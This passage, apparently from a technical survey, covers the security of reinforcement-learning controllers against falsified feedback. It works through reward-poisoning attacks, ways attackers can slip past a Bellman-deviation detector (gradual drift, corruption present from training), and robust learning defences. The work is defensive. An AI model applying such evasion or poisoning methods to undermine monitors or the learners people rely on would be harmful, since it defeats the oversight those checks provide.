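*DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the watermark's strength to the sensor readings and the detector's current estimate of how likely an attack is, balancing detection against control performance and energy use. It does this without prior knowledge of the system. For controllers that work from images, *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) combines an adaptive watermark with a learned model that predicts how actions change a compressed version of the image, so the defender is no longer model-free.

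None of this helps against the attacker that Rani and Franceschetti describe, who sees every command. The designer would have to move part of the loop out of the attacker's reach, for example by letting the actuator add the random variation itself and report it to the agent over a protected line.

### More averages and independent sensors

The agent can close the equal-value gap without a watermark by checking the averages of more than one function. Grimm and colleagues proved that the family of equivalent models shrinks with each new function that isn't a combination of the earlier ones, until only the true model is left. For the walker, ten suitable functions plus the constant one would determine all eleven probabilities at a state-action pair. The agent would then store as much as if it had counted the transitions, and would in effect have a model.

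Repeating the trusted-baseline test with a secret random score for each next state in place of r + γV̂(x′) takes only one extra number per pair and no transition model. If the scores come from a continuous distribution, any fixed error in the probabilities, including one between J and H, shifts the average with probability one. The shift may be small, so the test may require many visits. It also can't detect an exact simulation or a sufficiently long replay.

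To detect tampering that satisfies the check, the agent needs information that the attacker doesn't control. Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise call for observation channels that are harder to falsify, as well as better detectors. A second sensor on a separate line needs extra hardware and maintenance, but the agent can compare its readings with the reported states without using values or a model. Even occasional inspections can be enough. Suppose the attacker simulates the two-state machine perfectly while holding the real one in B. The reported state is G five sixths of the time, so three inspections at well-separated random times expose the attack with a probability of 99.5 percent.

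### Harm to the values and harm to the plant

A passed check does guarantee something about the agent's values. Suppose that the mean deviation at every pair, in the limit of many visits, is at most ξ in size. Let Q̃* be the optimal Q-function of the reported environment, with the attacker's probabilities and rewards, and let e be the largest difference between Q̂ and Q̃*. The argument that limited ε to b/(1 − γ) on clean data applies here too, with the reported environment in place of the real one:

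e ≤ ξ/(1 − γ)

For the two-state machine with ξ = 0.03, the agent's values are within 0.06 of the optimal values in the environment it is shown. If γ were 0.99, the same ξ would only guarantee that they are within 3.

If the reported rewards are real, such as payments the agent actually receives, this ensures that its expectations about them can't be far wrong. But the bound applies to the reported environment, which may be unrelated to the real one. In the inspection example, every mean deviation is zero and the agent appears to earn 0.83 per step, while the real machine earns nothing. This damage doesn't depend on any error in the reports, and a more accurate simulation only lets it continue for longer.

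The two environments are the same if the attacker controls only the actuator and the agent receives the true states and rewards. The bound then applies to the real plant, including the effects of the attacker's interference. If the agent doesn't receive the true rewards, the protection is incomplete again. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a controller that observes only the sequence of states, and establishes conditions under which an adversarial actuator can lower the reward without detection. For example, the actuator could replace the chosen action with one that leads to the same next states but uses more energy.

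## Feedback corrupted before a trusted baseline exists

The Bellman deviation compares new feedback with values that the agent learned while its feedback was still true. If an attacker is already present during training, the learned values are also corrupt and are consistent with the false feedback.

### Every reward function has consistent values

Suppose the agent that runs the two-state machine gets a second action in the bad state B. It can still wait, which returns the machine to the good state G with probability 0.5, or it can repair the machine, which gives a reward of −0.05 and always returns it to G. With γ = 0.5, the optimal values are 1.9 in G, 0.9 for repairing in B and 0.7 for waiting in B, so an agent with true feedback learns to repair.

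Now suppose the attacker falsifies a single number from the start of training, so that every repair appears to give a reward of −0.35. The agent's values converge to 1.875 in G, 0.5875 for repairing and 0.625 for waiting. The agent therefore learns to wait, and its true average reward drops from about 0.90 to 0.83 per step. Under the falsified feedback, a repair yields −0.35 + 0.5 × 1.875 = 0.5875 on average, which equals the agent's learned value for repairing. The mean Bellman deviation tends to zero at every state-action pair, so monitoring it for longer does not reveal the tampering.

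The same would happen with any other false cost. Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to two different tables reduces the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating this leads to the same table from every starting point, so each bounded reward function, true or false, has exactly one consistent set of values.

An attacker can also work backwards from the values. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, construct one of their attacks by choosing a Q-table that favours the desired behaviour and then calculating the rewards that make it exact:

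R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ · (expected maximum of Q′ in the next state)

If the attacker later leaves and true rewards return, the mean deviation at each pair settles at the false average reward minus the true one. This is −0.35 + 0.05 = −0.3 for repairs and zero everywhere else. The test would therefore flag the true rewards as tampered, and only if the agent still tried repairs occasionally.

### An agent that keeps learning

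An agent can end up in the same position after honest training if it keeps updating its values. Suppose an agent on the original machine, without repairs, has exact values and a constant learning rate α. The attacker then takes over and makes G persist with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9. At first the mean deviation at G is 0.125. But the updates lower the value of G from 1.875 to 1.667, which is the correct value in the attacker's simulation, and the deviations then average zero.

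The total evidence that such an agent can collect is limited. Since every deviation changes the table entry by α times its own size, the mean over n visits to a pair is exactly

(Q at the start − Q at the end) / (αn)

With bounded rewards the values stay bounded, so this mean tends to zero for any feedback whatsoever. At G with α = 0.1, the deviations add up to only about 2.1 over the entire attack:

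| Attacked visits to G | Mean deviation, agent keeps learning | Mean deviation, frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.125 |

The mean falls below the threshold of 0.03 after roughly 70 visits. With noisy rewards, the test needed about 840 visits to detect this attack reliably, so the mean would fall below the threshold long before the noise averaged out. A learning rate of 0.01 extends the 70 visits to about 700, which is still fewer than the test needs.

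The detector therefore needs a frozen copy of Q̂, while the agent can keep learning in a second table. If the machine ages, the frozen copy eventually becomes outdated, but renewing it can let an attacker tamper gradually. If the operator replaces the copy with the current table whenever the test finds nothing, the attacker can lower the persistence of G by 0.04 at a time. Each step causes a drift of at most 0.025, which is below the threshold, and after five steps the persistence is down to 0.7. Keeping the original copy as well would reveal the accumulated drift of 0.125, although ordinary wear would also add to that drift.

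### What corrupt rewards leave unknowable

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that, without further assumptions, no other check can recover the truth where the Bellman deviation fails. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. The corruption may come from an attacker, a faulty sensor or a programming error. An agent's regret is the true reward it misses compared with the best policy for its environment. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

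The proof pairs each environment with a second one in which a true reward of R becomes 1 − R and the corruption function is changed to keep the observed rewards the same. An agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically and has the same Bellman deviations in both. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to one per step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

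The theorem makes the extreme assumption that observed rewards may have no connection with the true ones. Everitt and colleagues therefore looked at easier cases, in which designers have made some states safe from corruption, at most q of the others are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high rewards are common. Even so, they constructed environments in which the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that could be corrupt. This holds both for an agent that maximizes the observed reward and for one that uses Bayesian reasoning to estimate the true reward. Two corrupt states are enough, because corruption can make the worst state look best and the best look worst, and the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is there.

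Information from elsewhere can solve this problem. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if the agent can learn the reward of one state while in another, as when a supervisor in the laboratory evaluates a situation that occurred outside. If the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, it can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time. In the second case, at most q of the observations are wrong, so the majority is right. For the machine, invoices that reach the operator by post would reveal the true cost of repairs. A trusted period serves the same purpose as a safe state, since the agent knows in advance that its feedback during that period is genuine.

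If no such data exist, an agent can still limit the damage by optimizing less hard. In a method called quantilisation, it chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is above some level, instead of going to the state with the highest. In an environment with many good states, where at most 0.1 percent of all states are corrupt, this keeps the average regret to about 0.06 per step, but the agent never finds out which states were corrupt.

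Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible to make its preferred policy the best by a certain margin. As a result, some actions that were better now trail by exactly that margin. The agent can use this pattern to work out which true rewards are compatible with the poisoned ones, then choose the policy whose worst-case score under those rewards is highest. In a four-state example, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defensive policy 0.03 and the optimal policy 0.34. An attacker willing to change the rewards more than necessary can avoid creating this pattern.

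### What poisoning can achieve

An attacker who poisons rewards may be able to choose the agent's resulting behaviour as well as distort its values. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied learners that work from a fixed set of recorded transitions. If every state-action pair occurs in the data, an attacker who knows the data and the learning method can teach any policy by changing only the rewards. These learners also estimate transition probabilities, but that doesn't protect them, because the recorded transitions are genuine. Counting next states wouldn't detect this attack either, though it would expose a man in the middle with a poor simulation.

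Zhang and colleagues instead attacked an agent that learns as it acts. Their attacker sees the agent's current Q-table and can change each reward by at most Δ. They proved that the agent's values eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true optimal ones. Let g be the most by which the attacker's preferred action falls short of the best action in any state the attacker cares about. The attack must therefore fail if Δ is below (1 − γ)g/2, but it can succeed if Δ is above (1 + γ)g/2.

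For the machine with repairs, waiting in B is worth 0.2 less than repairing, so the two general limits are 0.05 and 0.15. The exact limit for an attack that changes each reward by a fixed amount is 0.1. At this limit, the attacker lowers the rewards for G and for repairs by 0.1 and raises the reward for waiting by 0.1, which makes both actions in B worth 0.7. The two general limits differ by a factor of 3 here but by a factor of 199 at γ = 0.99, so they leave a wide range undecided when γ is close to 1.

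An attacker who adjusts the false rewards to the agent's current table can work much faster. On a chain of five states, Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the first 100,000 steps the agent spent without the desired policy. The count was about 9,430 under a fixed attack with changes of up to 0.2, and about 30 under an adaptive attack with changes of up to 1. The adaptive attack's higher limit accounts for some of this difference. With changes of at most 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no better than the fixed ones.

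The adaptive attack is faster than a fixed one but may be easier to detect, which these experiments did not measure. A fixed attack gives the agent one unchanging reward function, which has consistent values. The adaptive attacker's rewards depend on what the agent has learned so far, so the average reward for a given state-action pair may differ between early and late training. An agent that kept both averages could notice the difference.

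Other attackers have to limit the total amount of falsification. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked when this total can grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Their attacker leaves the rewards for the behaviour it wants unchanged and makes all alternatives look worse. Once the agent avoids the alternatives, the attacker has little left to falsify. Inflating the repair cost is an attack of this kind, because the attacker has to intervene only when the agent tries a repair.

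The analysis covers linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features of the state and action. Solving a convex optimization problem gives modified rewards that favour the desired actions by the largest possible margin while leaving the rewards for those actions unchanged. Poisoning with little tampering is possible exactly when this margin is positive. The features can prevent a positive margin. In a one-step problem, for example, an action whose features lie halfway between those of two others always earns the average of their rewards, so no linear reward function can make it better than both.

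Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested this prediction on three simulated control tasks, using features learned by a neural network. The agent adopted the attacker's policy in 97 to 100 percent of the cases where the calculation predicted the attack would succeed, and did not adopt it in 88 to 93 percent of the cases where the calculation predicted failure. Different training runs on the same task produced different features, some vulnerable and some robust. Protection therefore depends on how the agent represents the task, and a designer can't infer it from the physical system alone.

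### Rare corruption has to be large

All these attackers can change any reward. In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, Maity and Mitra (2025) considered an attacker who has only a small probability ε of being able to replace each reward. The learner uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the values of a fixed policy. Maity and Mitra proved that, for any ε above zero, the attacker can make the estimates converge to any values the learner can represent. In their illustration, corrupting one reward in a thousand caused a large error.

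The learner is so vulnerable because it averages its rewards, and even a rare value can move an average any distance if it is large enough. To make the average reward for repairs appear 0.3 lower by corrupting one reward in a thousand, the attacker has to report a reward of about −300 each time, which is easy to recognize among genuine rewards between −0.05 and 1. Instead of detecting the attack, the learner can therefore use averages that extreme values cannot move very far.

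### Learning in spite of corruption

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024), applies this idea to Q-learning. Instead of the latest reward, each update uses a trimmed mean of the rewards recorded so far for that state-action pair. The trimmed mean uses half of the data to set cut-offs for extreme values, then averages the other half so that values beyond the cut-offs don't distort the result. The learner has to know the corrupted fraction ε to decide how much to trim. However much data it collects, the estimated reward can remain wrong by an amount of order σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the genuine rewards. The algorithm is synchronous, meaning it updates every pair at every step, which requires a simulator or something equivalent.

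Robust-TD, Maity and Mitra's algorithm for temporal-difference learning, works with a single trajectory and values that are linear in a set of features. It keeps only widely spaced observations, which are almost independent, divides them into buckets and takes the median of the bucket averages. A corrupt reward can ruin the average of its bucket, but the median changes little as long as most buckets are clean. If the estimate still exceeds a cut-off, the algorithm replaces it with zero. The mean squared error in the learned weights then falls to order ε, so the typical error is of order √ε.

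The model behind Robust-TD permits any ε below one half, but its guarantee relies on a theorem about the median that can apply only if ε is below 1/48, or about 2 percent. This limit follows because the theorem requires at least twelve buckets per expected corrupt observation and at least four observations per bucket.

The third algorithm comes closest to the agent that Rani and Franceschetti describe, which follows one trajectory and updates one table entry at a time. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) again uses trimmed means and allows any ε below one half. The learner must be given an upper limit on ε and the frequency with which it visits the rarest state-action pair. A trimmed mean is reliable only with high probability, so the algorithm adds a cut-off for the cases where it fails. During an initial period, the algorithm treats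 every reward as zero. Afterwards, it resets an estimate to zero only if the estimate lies outside the range plausible for the amount of data so far. A second version needs no prior knowledge of how large or noisy the rewards are, because its cut-off grows slowly with time and eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

The remaining error is of order σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)), where λ is the share of steps spent at the rarest pair. In the slides for their 2026 conference presentation, Maity and Mitra stress that this error depends on how many rewards are corrupt, not on how large the false ones are. If the genuine rewards have no noise, σ is zero and the error disappears. The agent can then take the median of the rewards at each pair. In the machine example, it would find the true repair cost of 0.05 as long as more than half of the recorded costs were genuine.

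With noisy rewards, no algorithm can avoid an error of order σ√ε/(1 − γ). Maity and Mitra prove this with two environments that have different true values but produce the same observations, so no amount of data lets the agent distinguish them. Suppose the machine appears to give a bonus of 5 in one step out of a hundred, at random. In one environment the bonuses are genuine, and the rewards have a standard deviation σ of about 0.5. In the other, an attacker with ε = 0.01 invents them. The true average rewards differ by 0.05, which is σ√ε, so with γ = 0.5 the values differ by 0.1.

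In this example, an algorithm that discards the false bonuses would also discard genuine ones, or a genuine loss of 5 that occurs just as rarely. In a safety-critical plant, such losses may be the most important thing for the agent to learn.

These guarantees also assume that corruption occurs at random, with the same probability whatever the agent is doing. An attacker who falsifies only repair costs violates this assumption. Once the agent has learned to wait, it is in B about one sixth of the time. If it tries a repair on 5 percent of those occasions, repairs, and therefore false rewards, make up less than 1 percent of all steps. But every recorded repair cost is false, so the trimmed mean and the median both come out at 0.35.

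A man in the middle replaces all the feedback, including the states, which all three algorithms assume to be true. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends the approach to false states, but in its model, too, each sample is corrupted independently with a fixed probability. Robust learning therefore protects against scattered bad data but not against an attacker who controls the whole link.

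### Discarding data and raising an alarm

Counting how often the cut-off in these algorithms takes effect would be a poor way to detect tampering. Like a detector's threshold, the cut-off compares an average with a limit, but it only keeps an occasional bad estimate from spoiling the values and doesn't alert the operator. Maity and Mitra proved that, after the initial period, it will most likely never take effect, with or without an attack, because the trimmed mean has already dealt with the extreme values.

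Exceeding the threshold for the mean Bellman deviation prompts a decision, such as whether to inspect the plant or cut the link, but leaves the data unchanged. Mistakes with this threshold do more harm than mistakes with the cut-off. If the cut-off wrongly rejects an estimate, the agent loses little because it gets another on its next visit to the state-action pair. With the threshold, a false alarm may stop production, and a missed attack can continue indefinitely.

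An agent could use both methods, learning its values with a robust algorithm and then freezing them for the Bellman test. Any error remaining in those values would then limit the test. In the example with the bonuses, the two possible sets of values are 0.1 apart, so any table is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two worlds. With an error of even 0.05, the published condition does not guarantee detection of the attack that lowers the persistence of G to 0.7. Subtracting a baseline would avoid this problem but requires a trusted period.
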